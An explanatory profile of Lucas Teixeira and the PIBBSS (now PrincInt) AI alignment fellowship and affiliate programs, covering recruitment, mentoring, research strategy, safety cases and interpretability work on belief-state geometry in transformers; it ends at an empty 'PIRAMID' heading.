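# Lucas Teixeira on running interdisciplinary AI alignment fellowships and mentoring researchers

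## Who Lucas Teixeira is and what the two programs do

Lucas Teixeira leads research at Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), a nonprofit that brings scientists and scholars from other fields into AI alignment. The organization was originally called PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and most of the writing about it uses that name. It still called itself PIBBSS in a funding memo from around January 2025, but by January 2026 it was advertising posts as "PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS". Its summer program is still called the PIBBSS Fellowship.

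AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, and of telling whether they do. Engineers train modern neural networks on data instead of writing out their rules, so even the engineers only partly understand why a network behaves as it does. A network may behave well in testing for reasons that no longer hold later.

### The founding idea

Nora Ammann and a co-founder known as TJ started PIBBSS in 2021. They began from the observation that other things behaved intelligently long before computers did. Brains plan and ant colonies coordinate, and researchers in many disciplines have spent decades working out how. In its first call for fellows, for the summer of 2022, PIBBSS listed evolutionary biology, ecology, neuroscience, linguistics, political economy, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies among the fields it wanted applicants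 from.

After that first summer, PIBBSS explained its reasoning, which it called "the PIBBSS bet". These disciplines already understand a good deal about complex behavior, and that knowledge could help ground the work of alignment researchers, who often have to reason about systems nobody has built yet. People trained in different methods may also notice problems that the field has neglected. The organizers warned that natural systems and AI designs differ, sometimes in ways that ruin the comparison, and they were "skeptical of 'interdisciplinary for the sake of it'". A project needed a specific reason why the borrowed field should help.

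Two projects from the second summer show what the borrowing looks like. *Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship 2023*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, describes the work of Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behavior of predatory army ants. Lutz ran experiments to find out whether a group of language models might develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks, and what those abilities might be. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulation in which artificial agents work out a community's unwritten rules by watching who complies and who breaks them. While Lutz mostly borrowed a question, Oldenburg borrowed more of the mechanisms, including property norms and compensation for work that benefits the group.

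Teixeira, who arrived later, reads the founding idea as a plan for PIBBSS to learn from existing stand-ins for the advanced AI that alignment researchers worry about, since that AI was not yet available to study. Teixeira gave this reading in the comments under *Why I funded PIBBSS* (September 2024) by Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, another AI safety training program. On this view, present-day deep learning systems are stand-ins too. Teixeira thinks they are probably closer to advanced AI than a brain or an ant colony is, but that researchers who forget they are stand-ins make different mistakes.

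### Teixeira's career

Teixeira trained in philosophy, anthropology and computer science. They then held two jobs at Conjecture, an AI company, according to the biography in PIBBSS's memo on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. As "Applied Epistemologist", Teixeira used the history and philosophy of science to help researchers who were stuck, and also helped run Refine, an incubator for people with unusual ideas about alignment. They later became a research engineer on Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's plan for AI that reasons in ways people can follow. The first job looks a lot like managing research at PIBBSS. The second presumably gave Teixeira some of the experience with language models that they have since cited as a reason for bringing theory and experiment together early.

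Teixeira joined PIBBSS in the autumn of 2023, in about late October according to Nora Ammann's *New Executive Team & Board* (1 July 2024), which puts the arrival "a bit over 8 months" earlier. Teixeira's first role was research manager and collaborator for the affiliates, the established researchers whom PIBBSS was about to take on. Ammann, who had led the organization since 2021, was leaving for the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, and moved to PIBBSS's newly formed board. Teixeira and Dušan Nešić took over jointly. Teixeira took charge of research, and Nešić continued to run operations after about two years in that role.

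Teixeira seems to have influenced strategy before becoming head of research. Ammann wrote in the discussion under Kidd's post that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs", and that she thought about what to change, at first mostly by herself and later with Teixeira. The two settled on keeping theoretical ambition while tying it more closely to experiments, a change Teixeira continued as head of research.

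In September 2025, Teixeira's profile on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and argue, still listed them as "Co-Director (Research)". Their public work in 2026 has focused more on physics than on fellowships. In April they gave the keynote at a workshop, which a colleague wrote up in PrincInt's *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*. In July they co-wrote PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*, which announced an internal research division that uses statistical physics to study what neural networks compute.

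### The fellowship and the affiliate program

The fellowship lasts three months, full time. It pairs a researcher from another field, typically someone late in a PhD or in a postdoc, with an experienced alignment researcher who mentors them on one project where the two fields meet. Applicants don't need a project of their own. In its latest call, PIBBSS offers to help them find one, along with a mentor, during the interviews. Cohorts run to about 20 people. For 2026, the stipend was $4,000 a month plus housing support in London, or $3,000 a month with accommodation in Cape Town.

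Affiliates are more experienced than fellows and stay longer. PrincInt's home page describes six to twelve months of support for "established researchers", at $6,000 to $10,000 a month. Affiliates work in-house and develop their own line of research, while Teixeira manages them and sometimes collaborates with them. There are far fewer affiliates than fellows; according to the funding memo, there were six when about 50 people had gone through the fellowship.

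PIBBSS sketched the affiliate program after the 2022 fellowship, before Teixeira joined, as something for people "already able to pursue (PIBBSS-style) research independently". The first call for affiliates went out on 10 October 2023, according to the dates on LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page, probably a couple of weeks before Teixeira started. The first affiliates began in January 2024, and Teixeira has worked with the program since then.

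Teixeira distinguishes the two programs by risk. In reply to a question under Kidd's post, they wrote that the affiliateship is for "lower variance" and the fellowship for "higher variance", meaning that the fellowship accepts a wider spread of results, including dead ends, in the hope of some surprises. They linked this difference to who selects the participants. Mentors make the final decision on fellows. The choice of affiliates depends more on the tastes of Teixeira and the horizon scanning team, because they will be supporting the affiliates. The horizon scanning team surveys research agendas and looks for academics who might contribute.

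PIBBSS sorts its work into talent interventions, research interventions and field-building, which covers workshops, talks and reading groups. A talent intervention trains people from varied backgrounds to work on AI safety, and the fellowship is the main example. A research intervention supports new lines of technical work, as the affiliate program does. These categories imply different tests of success. A talent intervention succeeds if a fellow stays in the field and does good work there, even if the fellow's project fails, whereas an affiliate whose research direction fails has at best produced a useful negative result.

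In practice the two programs overlap quite a bit. The organizers concluded after 2022 that focusing on research output was a healthy way to change someone's career, so fellows spend their summer doing research. Some 2023 fellows later became affiliates. The memo classes horizon scanning as a talent intervention, but Nešić described it in a comment on Kidd's post as, among other things, a way to find affiliates.

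Still, Teixeira uses the distinction to limit their own authority. They prefer research that gets quick feedback from present-day AI systems. But they told Kidd that PIBBSS, particularly the fellowship, is "largely a talent intervention" that serves the whole field, so its portfolio should not stop at "the limits of my research taste". They thought there was a case for hosting work that lacks such feedback, especially since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a home for purely theoretical alignment research, had recently changed course.

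### The cohorts, 2022 to 2026

The first fellowship ran for twelve weeks from mid-June 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows could work from a shared office in Prague, and everyone met at two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague. PIBBSS wrote in *What can we learn from biological and social systems* that it organized the program with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative.

Ammann and Nešić ran the second, from June to September 2023, for 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows worked remotely for the first half and then spent six weeks together in Prague. The organizers found the time together very valuable, and in 2024 they held all three months at LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in London. The 2024 cohort was smaller; PIBBSS lists twelve fellows in its retrospective, one of them part-time. Clem von Stengel ran the program that summer as its first dedicated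 director.

PIBBSS advertised the 2025 fellowship on 24 December 2024 and two weeks later added a track on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together. The size of the 2025 cohort can only be estimated from alumni totals. The first three summers add up to 50 fellows, which matches the memo's figure, and PrincInt counted 73 alumni by February 2026. Only the 2025 summer separates those totals, so that cohort probably had a little over 20 people, unless PrincInt also counts former affiliates as alumni.

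The summer 2026 cohort ran in London. The organization then scheduled its first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027.

Teixeira had no part in running the first two summers. The 2024 selection was under way by February, while Ammann was still director, and the leadership changed at about the time the fellows arrived in London. The 2025 cohort is the first that Teixeira and Nešić led from the call for applications onward.

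### Who wrote what

Teixeira has published little as sole author about mentoring or running programs. The most direct statements are the two comments under Kidd's post, one replying to Kidd and the other to a reader, Adam Scholl, who had asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin. Teixeira's other comments are mostly about technical matters, such as what tests of an AI system can and cannot establish. In autumn 2024, Teixeira also posted an essay on research strategy, *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, under the PIBBSS heading on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work.

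Several other texts are joint work, including the PIRAMID announcement. Teixeira's profile also lists the 2024 retrospective and both calls for the 2025 fellowship among their posts, but Nešić added all three to Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page, and the retrospective is written as "we" throughout. Its opinions are the organization's, and there is no way to tell which sentences Teixeira wrote.

The funding memo is harder to attribute. It has no individual byline and describes Teixeira, like everyone on the team, in the third person. But Teixeira told Kidd that their preference for quick feedback from experiments was "present in the language" of the memo, so the memo is fair evidence of their views on research method and weaker evidence of their other views.

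Much of the detailed evidence on how the fellowship works comes from reports on its first two summers, and so describes a program that Teixeira took over from other people. PIBBSS published the report on the 2022 summer about ten months before Teixeira joined. Ammann and Nešić published the report on the second summer in February 2024, when Teixeira was already on the staff, but they based it on an internal report from September 2023.

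## Recruiting researchers from other fields and mentoring them

The first fellowship, in 2022, drew 121 applicants. The organizers gave about 60 of them a work task, invited about 40 to an interview and ended up with 20 fellows, according to a footnote in PIBBSS's report on that summer.

Of the 20, six had almost no exposure to AI risk beforehand, ten knew of it but not the technical discussion, and four had technical exposure. So the selectors had to judge most people on their work in other fields and guess how well it would carry over.

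Dušan Nešić described the 2024 selection process in a comment under Ryan Kidd's post about funding PIBBSS. Board members, alumni, mentors and other people who knew the organization well read CVs and letters of motivation. Applicants who passed that stage did a work trial, which included writing a research proposal. Interviews and matching with mentors followed, then the final decision. Nešić added that the number of people passing the first stage had stayed level for two years while applications grew, because PIBBSS had raised its bar.

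For the winter 2026 cohort, PIBBSS asks for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, optionally, samples of work. Candidates then go through three interview stages, in which they discuss their interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor. The published stages no longer include a separate work trial. This probably helps someone who knows a lot about ecology and very little about alignment, since they can work out the proposal in conversation.

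### Who applied, and what academia wanted from them

PIBBSS has recruited increasingly senior fellows. In 2022, fellows with little research experience struggled more and needed more structure than the program gave them, so the organizers became less willing to take anyone below graduate level. Ammann and Nešić estimated that the average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience than in 2022. Fellows that year were typically finishing a PhD or doing a postdoc. PIBBSS reported that seniority rose again in 2024, when the cohort included Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto.

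PIBBSS also had a strategic reason for this. Alignment is short of mentors, and PIBBSS argued in its funding memo that it could ease the shortage by producing people who could lead their own research. Liokumovich, for instance, planned to direct students toward related projects after the fellowship.

PIBBSS found some fields much easier to recruit from than others. In 2022 it did well with philosophy, physics, complex systems and the brain sciences, and acceptably with biology and computational social science. It did poorly with legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology, which the organizers called a missed opportunity. The imbalance continued in 2023, when most fellows worked on natural or biological systems. Ammann and Nešić wrote only that "it just so happens" that they had got further with those communities. One exception was Gabriel Weil, a law professor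 who studied how tort law could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. PIBBSS's call for 2025 also invited people from mathematics, philosophy and engineering, though philosophers had taken part since the first summer.

Academic careers also conflicted with what the organizers wanted from a three-month program. After 2022, PIBBSS wrote that outside obligations could reduce the time fellows spent on their projects and influence which topics they chose and how they scoped them. It suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when forum posts would have let alignment researchers see and criticize the ideas sooner. PIBBSS planned to be more careful about accepting people with competing incentives and to push fellows to release intermediate work.

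The move toward seniority makes that caution hard to apply, since a postdoc's next job usually depends on papers. PIBBSS seems to have accepted paper-writing anyway, since its 2024 retrospective lists "more publication-ready research outputs" among the improvements on the year before.

### Higher and lower variance

Adam Scholl asked whether PIBBSS would admit a Darwin, a Carnot or a Shannon. Lucas Teixeira said yes, because a preference for quick feedback from experiments didn't rule such people out. Teixeira also described the fellowship as higher-variance and the affiliateship as lower-variance. They added that fellowship applicants go through a longer process, with a selection committee, before mentors decide. They said the affiliateship's closer fit with the staff's tastes was incidental.

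Suppose a mathematician with an excellent record has an untested idea about how goals form in learning systems. To become a fellow, the mathematician has to win the committee's approval and then find one mentor who wants to spend a summer on the idea, but Teixeira doesn't have to like it. Something close to this happened in 2023, when Martín Soto, mentored by the longtime alignment theorist Abram Demski, looked for an algorithm that would satisfy a loosely specified set of properties from decision theory. The algorithm Soto found had many of the properties but lacked some important ones.

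The same mathematician's research record would help them become an affiliate, since Nešić wrote that PIBBSS chooses affiliates mainly on proven research, through personal recommendations and a few small public rounds. PIBBSS would probably scrutinize the idea more closely, though. In April 2024 it described the affiliate program as support to "quickly test, develop, and iterate on high upside research directions". An untested idea fits that description if someone can think of an experiment for it. If nobody can, the fellowship seems better for both the mathematician and PIBBSS. It would also waste less money if it didn't work out. According to the memo, an extra fellow costs about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate about $50,000 for six.

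Later events support Teixeira's remark about taste. In summer 2024 PIBBSS hired three collaborators to set technical priorities for the affiliateship and begin scouting for it. They included Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician whose interests included quantum field theory, and Lauren Greenspan, who had trained in high-energy physics. An affiliate post can also work as a long trial for a job. By July 2026, according to PrincInt, several members of a recent cohort of affiliates were leading PIRAMID, its in-house division for physics-based interpretability, and Vaintrob was running one of the three teams.

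PIBBSS has wavered on which program to favor. In the April 2024 post, written while Nora Ammann was still director, it said it was moving away from general talent programs and toward research directions its own staff found promising. By January 2025 it was telling donors it would spend extra money on more fellows before more affiliates.

### Kidd's "Connectors"

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000, the minimum it asked for. Part of the reason was a type of researcher that MATS, the program Kidd co-directs, calls a "Connector". Connectors join exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes found new research paradigms. They are hard to find, take years to develop and are in little demand on the job market. The few who succeed tend to become well known and build organizations or teams around themselves.

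Kidd thought MATS was a poor place to train them. It lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, when 12 to 24 months would be ideal. It chose people more for their fit with established mentors than for their original ideas. It also taught scientific and engineering skills more than how to come up with research questions or spot gaps in a field. Kidd thought PIBBSS looked better suited and had a decent record of bringing in experienced academics from outside computer science. Ammann agreed on both counts.

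By Kidd's criteria, the argument fits the affiliate program better than the fellowship, because affiliates stay longer and pursue their own ideas. The fellowship lasts only a few weeks longer than MATS's basic program and also leaves the final choice to mentors. In 2026 PrincInt came closer to Kidd's ideal length with two-year postdocs at the Fields Institute in Toronto. Mathematicians and AI safety researchers mentor the fellows there, but the postdocs cover only the mathematics of interpretability.

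Besides worrying that PIBBSS was drifting toward mainstream interpretability, Kidd had doubts about how it chose people. Kidd hadn't examined the selection process, but knew that MATS had trouble choosing its own mentors and applicants, and thought a portfolio of blue-sky research must be even harder to choose. Kidd urged PIBBSS to publish how it selects applicants and prioritizes research, and to ask for feedback.

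Nešić replied by describing the stages above, and said the system had worked at the program's current size but would need to become more robust if the fellowship grew. Nešić told Kidd who read the applications and in what order, but little about what made one speculative proposal better than another. For affiliates, Nešić pointed to the horizon scanning reports, the first of which was due within a month. Clem von Stengel, who had just run the 2024 fellowship, conceded more readily that publishing and seeking feedback was important and that PIBBSS didn't do it very well. Von Stengel wanted feedback from outside AI safety as well as within it.

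A recent mentor who works on interpretability argued that a program that takes only the top tenth of applicants by competence is less likely to get the most varied intellectual backgrounds, so PIBBSS adds something by accepting people whom MATS might turn down. The mentor also wanted 10 to 20% of each cohort to do empirical work, because theorists and experimenters learn from being around each other. Ammann favored 10 to 15% and feared that the program would start to lose its character above 20%.

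### How the mentoring works

Fellows start learning about AI risk before the summer begins. In 2022 they spent six weeks in a reading group, then went to an opening retreat. The retreat included lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, and sessions on where analogies between natural and artificial systems fail. The organizers later judged that they had taught too little machine learning for fellows who wanted to work on current systems.

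Mentors help fellows navigate the field and apply what they already know to it. In 2023, most mentors had one fellow and some had two. Mentoring a capable fellow can take little effort. One mentor told the organizers that in meetings they mostly listened to what the fellow had found that week, encouraged them to continue, and offered resources and introductions. Ammann and Nešić chose which comments to publish, so this mentor's experience was presumably easier than most.

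A handful of 2023 fellows had no mentor. PIBBSS had suggested this the year before as a way around the shortage of mentors, with organizers, peers and junior AI researchers helping instead. It let fellows work without a mentor only if the organizers were excited about the research direction and had good evidence that the person could work independently. The organizers thought this "essentially worked well", which is encouraging, though they had picked the people most likely to manage alone.

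Another change in 2023 was meant to get more research written up. Fellows began submitting reports at the start, middle and end of the summer, covering their goal, their plan, how the work might reduce AI risk, and their progress. Each report also included a pre-mortem, in which fellows imagined that their project had failed and asked why. A closing symposium gave them a public deadline and drew about 170 visitors. Ammann and Nešić credited the reports with more and better output. The reports may have helped, but that year's fellows were also more experienced and spent six weeks working in the same office, so it is hard to know how much the reports contributed.

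The shared residency was meant to give fellows colleagues as well as a mentor. One 2023 fellow said they gained about ten actual or potential collaborators through the program, and met roughly 30 new people they would feel comfortable approaching with research questions.

PIBBSS identified a different obstacle for senior theorists, many of whom have never done machine learning engineering. The PIBBSS memo describes pairing them with experienced engineers, who also teach them to maintain code so that experiments can grow and others can reproduce them. Teixeira's own mentoring is most visible here. A note in the memo cites Teixeira's engineering experience at Conjecture in explaining how PIBBSS improved the quality and pace of experiments by Adam Shai, a neuroscientist and affiliate.

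That help may not have reached the fellows to the same degree. In 2024 the PIBBSS retrospective listed technical support for experiments, a closer-knit cohort and more structured support after the fellowship among the areas for improvement. The need for a closer-knit cohort is a bit surprising, since this was the first one to spend all three months in one place. PIBBSS had cut the closing retreat to save money, and found that a clean ending mattered more than expected.

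### Methodological therapy

Before joining PIBBSS, Teixeira belonged to a three-person epistemology team at Conjecture that studied how researchers produce knowledge. *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) presents the team's proposal for a more unusual way of helping researchers. Adam Shimi wrote the post and contributed the overall perspective and the therapy metaphor, which came from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Teixeira contributed the focus on interviews and on researchers' actual mental habits. Daniel Clothiaux broadened the idea to include more alternative methods and added insights from the literature.

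The team began by asking alignment researchers where they got stuck. The most common answer was running experiments, followed by formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems. The team wondered whether researchers always needed to do these things. It suspected that they were following "cached methodologies", ideas about how research should go that had become so familiar that nobody noticed they were choices.

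The therapy starts with a conversation about the researcher's aims and habits. The helper then looks through the history of science for people who achieved similar aims in other ways, and asks what those approaches made possible and where they failed. Before suggesting a change, the helper also has to ask what the existing habit is good for and what harm changing it might do.

A researcher may assume that the only way to learn whether a statement is true is to prove it. Shimi's counterexample is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Complexity theorists gathered evidence for it without a proof, by connecting it to many other problems and studying where approximation algorithms fail. A stuck researcher might look for similar indirect evidence before spending another six months on a proof.

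A commenter with a physics PhD objected that every historical example in the post still used at least one of the four activities. Physicists also divide the labor, so a theorist who runs no experiments may be relying on someone else's. Shimi replied that the post disputed the belief that science *always* requires a given activity. The commenter thought this was obvious, then recalled using a supervisor's methods as a student before fully understanding their assumptions, partly because of the pressure to keep publishing. The commenter concluded that good thinking depends on not having competing incentives, which is close to what PIBBSS had found with its first fellows.

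Another reader pointed out that a researcher's other habits will have adapted to the old method, so replacing it is likely to make some things worse, at least at first. The reader suggested experimenting on newcomers, who have less to lose. Shimi agreed that replacement should come late, after researchers have seen their own habits and some credible alternatives. The team planned to try the approach with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the participants in Refine, Conjecture's incubator.

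Teixeira stayed interested in how science works. In 2024 they named *Inventing Temperature* and *Exploratory Experiments* among the works that had most shaped their view of experiment, and Shimi's post mentions both thermometry and exploratory experiments. But neither Teixeira's comments nor the PIBBSS memo connects methodological therapy to mentoring fellows or affiliates.

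## Which cross-field research succeeds, and why

The earliest evidence comes from the 2022 fellowship, before Teixeira joined. In an appendix to its report on the program, PIBBSS sorted the 18 projects by the area of alignment they addressed and compared how they went.

Nine of the 18 were conceptual: four in agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimization are), three in complex systems, and two in digital minds or brain-inspired AI. Roughly half of the nine gained what PIBBSS called research momentum, and it judged them the most consistent part of the portfolio.

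Another five projects tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to prosaic alignment, which aims to make systems built with current machine-learning methods safe. Their results varied more, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The projects that did well tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning. Five projects is a small sample, though, and PIBBSS gave no success rate for them to compare with the conceptual half.

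PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. Decision theorists and agent foundations researchers already ask similar questions in similar terms, so the program only had to guide fellows toward the versions that matter for alignment. A biologist who wants to use evolutionary theory to explain how a neural network learns first has to decide what in training corresponds to concepts such as fitness or inheritance. PIBBSS thought nobody understood such correspondences well enough yet. But the conceptual projects' benefit for safety was mostly indirect. They might help people foresee how AI will behave, or give later researchers something to build on.

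In a comment on Kidd's post, Nora Ammann described theoretical ideas that had seemed compelling but never led to anything tangible. She thought theorists who worked without experiments were badly placed to know what to do next or whether they were making progress. She wanted PIBBSS to help people find tests for projects that lacked them, rather than drop those projects, and to develop early ideas until they had enough evidence to win support elsewhere.

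### Teixeira's case for early experiments

Teixeira's argument starts from the fact that alignment researchers worry most about future systems, which they can't observe. Teixeira denies that this forces them to settle the philosophy first, then turn it into mathematics, and leave the engineering for last.

Researchers can study imperfect stand-ins instead, such as brains, societies and today's neural networks. Teixeira also thinks new concepts develop better when researchers can quickly check them against something real. Teixeira bases this on their own work with language models and their reading of the history of science. If this is right, someone with a new theory of how AI systems work should try it on current models while its concepts are still taking shape.

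Testing ideas on a stand-in gives quick feedback, but that feedback is about the stand-in. A theorist who adjusts an idea every week to fit current language models may end up with an idea that fits nothing else. PIBBSS showed some awareness of this in its funding memo. It wanted to choose experiments on current models that could lead to theories independent of any particular model. It also criticized interpretability researchers for making too little effort to refute their own explanations, and other machine-learning researchers for chasing benchmark scores. But it didn't explain how to do the hard part, predicting which results would carry over.

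The 2022 results don't fit the argument neatly, because the projects that progressed most consistently were conceptual. Teixeira could reply that a theory can keep progressing for years without being right, and Ammann's complaint would support that reply. The prosaic projects fit better. If fellows struggled because they knew too little machine learning, pairing theorists with engineers, as PIBBSS later did, was a sensible remedy. Still, the 2022 cohort didn't really test quick feedback, because only two of the 18 projects were mainly experimental and PIBBSS didn't report how well they did.

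### Weird ideas and the Darwin question

Kidd worried about a drift toward mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because he wanted PIBBSS to be a home for "weird ideas". He valued risky basic research, which existing institutions neglected, because it might matter a great deal if alignment proved harder than expected.

Teixeira answered that PIBBSS still aimed mainly at new conceptual frameworks, without pressure to produce short-term applications. An idea can be tested on a language model and still be very strange. Teixeira acknowledged that their preference for quick experiments had influenced the first group of affiliates most, and repeated that the fellowship shouldn't be limited to their own taste.

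The mentor who wanted 10 to 20% of fellows to do empirical work thought about half of those should study interpretability, which means one or two people in a cohort of 20. The mentor also pointed out that interpretability is unsettled enough to need odd ideas. With so few people involved, Kidd's worry seems exaggerated for the fellowship. It was more justified for the affiliate program, where the staff's tastes had more influence.

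Another reader doubted that the insurance would work. The reader argued that if AI improves gradually, companies will use easier safety methods that depend on gradual progress, however good the theory is. If it improves suddenly, those methods will fail, and the companies probably won't have switched to anything better. After an exchange with Kidd, the reader was more persuaded by the argument that agent foundations could help people oversee alignment research done by AI.

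Adam Scholl challenged Teixeira's reading of history. Scholl agreed that the founding work of a science usually involves evidence, but thought it often does so in ways that scientists of the time would barely recognize. Scholl found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback from existing systems. Teixeira agreed that methods change as a science forms, but suspected that contemporaries found the new ones less alien than Scholl supposed. Teixeira claimed no expertise and said they would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day.

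Carnot and Shannon probably did benefit from nearby industry, since Carnot wrote about steam engines and Shannon worked at Bell Labs. But that is a much weaker condition than getting quick feedback. Darwin, whom Teixeira left out of that part of the answer, is the harder case, because more than twenty years passed between the *Beagle*'s return and *On the Origin of Species*. PIBBSS might well have admitted Darwin, as Teixeira said it would, but a three- or six-month program would have had trouble telling whether his work was succeeding.

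### Safety cases as a common purpose

In autumn 2024 Teixeira posted an essay that gives basic researchers a different kind of guidance, centered on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The essay is joint work, so it reflects a shared position more than Teixeira's personal one.

The model for AI safety cases is nuclear power. American regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years, and they publish guidance on acceptable methods and assumptions. Those calculations rely on nuclear physics. Teixeira and their co-authors argued that AI has no comparable science, so nobody could yet make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. They wanted today's basic research to aim at making such safety cases possible.

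For this they borrowed Donald Stokes's idea of use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding with a practical use in mind. Louis Pasteur studied microorganisms both to understand biology and to solve public health problems. They cite Shannon here too, since information theory grew out of the wartime need for secure communications. This seems a better answer to Scholl than the one in the comments, because researchers must have a purpose but can take as long as they need.

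The essay also discusses what the historian Peter Galison calls "trading zones", where people from different fields work together without first agreeing on everything. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked together on transmitters. The physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamics, while the engineers saw it as a device that had to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. Physical theory helped the engineers design microwave circuits, and the engineers' input-output approach influenced the physicists' later work on quantum electrodynamics. Teixeira and their co-authors hoped safety cases could bring different fields together in the same way. Applied scientists would try to build them, basic researchers would look for the missing knowledge, and policymakers would turn the results into standards.

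A reader noticed that governments had organized the radio work around one urgent military goal, and asked whether safe AI would need science on a similar scale. The reply was that large-scale coordination would greatly improve the outlook, but that the roles of government, companies and universities still needed thought. The co-authors also admitted in a footnote that they were using a tool for describing collaborations as a plan for starting them.

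The essay's most practical part for PIBBSS is a way of sorting basic research by whether applied scientists can see why it matters for safety and whether the researchers themselves have safety in mind. Much of mechanistic interpretability meets both criteria. Agent foundations researchers care about safety, but few applied scientists can follow their work, so they need people who can explain it. Most work in neuroscience and physics meets neither criterion. Unless someone finds those researchers and directs them to useful problems, they may contribute nothing to safety or even accidentally speed up AI development. The essay gives computational mechanics as an example of a field that needed this help.

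### Adam Shai and computational mechanics

Scientists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theory describes what an ideal predictor must track. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, began applying it to AI on a separate grant and continued as a PIBBSS affiliate. He worked with Paul Riechers, a specialist in the theory, and with Teixeira and two others.

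Shai's forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), explains the idea with a simple machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. Suppose an observer knows this pattern but starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should give it a probability of two thirds and the random bit one third. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed one, and the observer now knows where the machine is in its cycle. If a 0 follows, the two possibilities become equally likely.

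Each set of probabilities is a belief state. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the machine, then the belief after seeing symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

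With three hidden states, every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The theory therefore gave the team the unusually specific prediction that a network trained only to guess Mess3's next symbol should arrange its internal activity in the same fractal.

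In the paper based on the post, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on Mess3 sequences. At each position they recorded 64 numbers from its residual stream, the running record that its layers read from and add to. They then used linear regression to convert those numbers into the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared.

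A regression with 64 inputs might find patterns that aren't there, but shuffling which belief went with which input made every point collapse to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the regression was fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest.

Their second experiment used a process in which two random bits determine the third. Different beliefs about this process often lead to the same prediction of the next symbol, so a network could in principle merge them, but this one kept them separate. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The network seemed to be storing information about symbols beyond the next one, though the team had to combine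 all its layers to find it.

These were tiny systems, with at most five hidden states and three symbols. The experiments also didn't show that the network used the beliefs it represented.

PIBBSS's claim that its engineering help improved these experiments comes from a funding request, though Teixeira did contribute enough to be a co-author, listed second of five. Shai and colleagues presented the paper in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ammann called the project a great example of PIBBSS developing an early idea, but added that the idea was already fairly mature by PIBBSS's standards. PIBBSS probably sped up and improved a project that was already good.

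Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organization devoted to this approach. In July 2025 Simplex reported that it had worked out how a transformer's attention mechanism, which processes a whole passage in parallel, can approximate step-by-step belief updating. It had also mentored fellows at MATS and PIBBSS.

The idea has since held up in much larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial processes. The models had not been trained on these processes, yet the team could read the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing those beliefs with unrelated ones made the models' predictions much worse, which is good evidence that the models use the original beliefs. The team had chosen processes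 that the models could predict well, and three of its six members came from Simplex.

Ordinary language is a harder test because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that the model also tracked an artificial hidden variable planted in natural-looking text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026), with support from Simplex, searched for similar shapes in models trained on ordinary text.

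It is less clear how much this helps safety. A reader of Simplex's report asked whether work this foundational might contribute more to AI capabilities than to safety, the risk Teixeira and their co-authors had raised about basic research in general.

As research, though, this is the best case for Teixeira's argument. An outsider brought a theory from another field, tested it on a small network and built a research program on the result. The work also required a theory developed enough to make a precise prediction, a condition missing from Teixeira's argument. A fellow who arrives with a loose analogy from biology can run experiments just as quickly but learn much less from them.

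Gabriel Weil's paper on tort law, begun during the 2023 fellowship, succeeded in another way. It was about who should pay when AI causes harm, so it needed no experiments on language models. Lawyers already have concepts for that question, so the paper fits the 2022 finding about shared vocabulary better than it fits Teixeira's case for feedback. Teixeira was arguing about how to understand AI systems, so Weil's paper doesn't contradict him, but it suggests that PIBBSS was wise not to apply his argument to everyone.

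### PIRAMID

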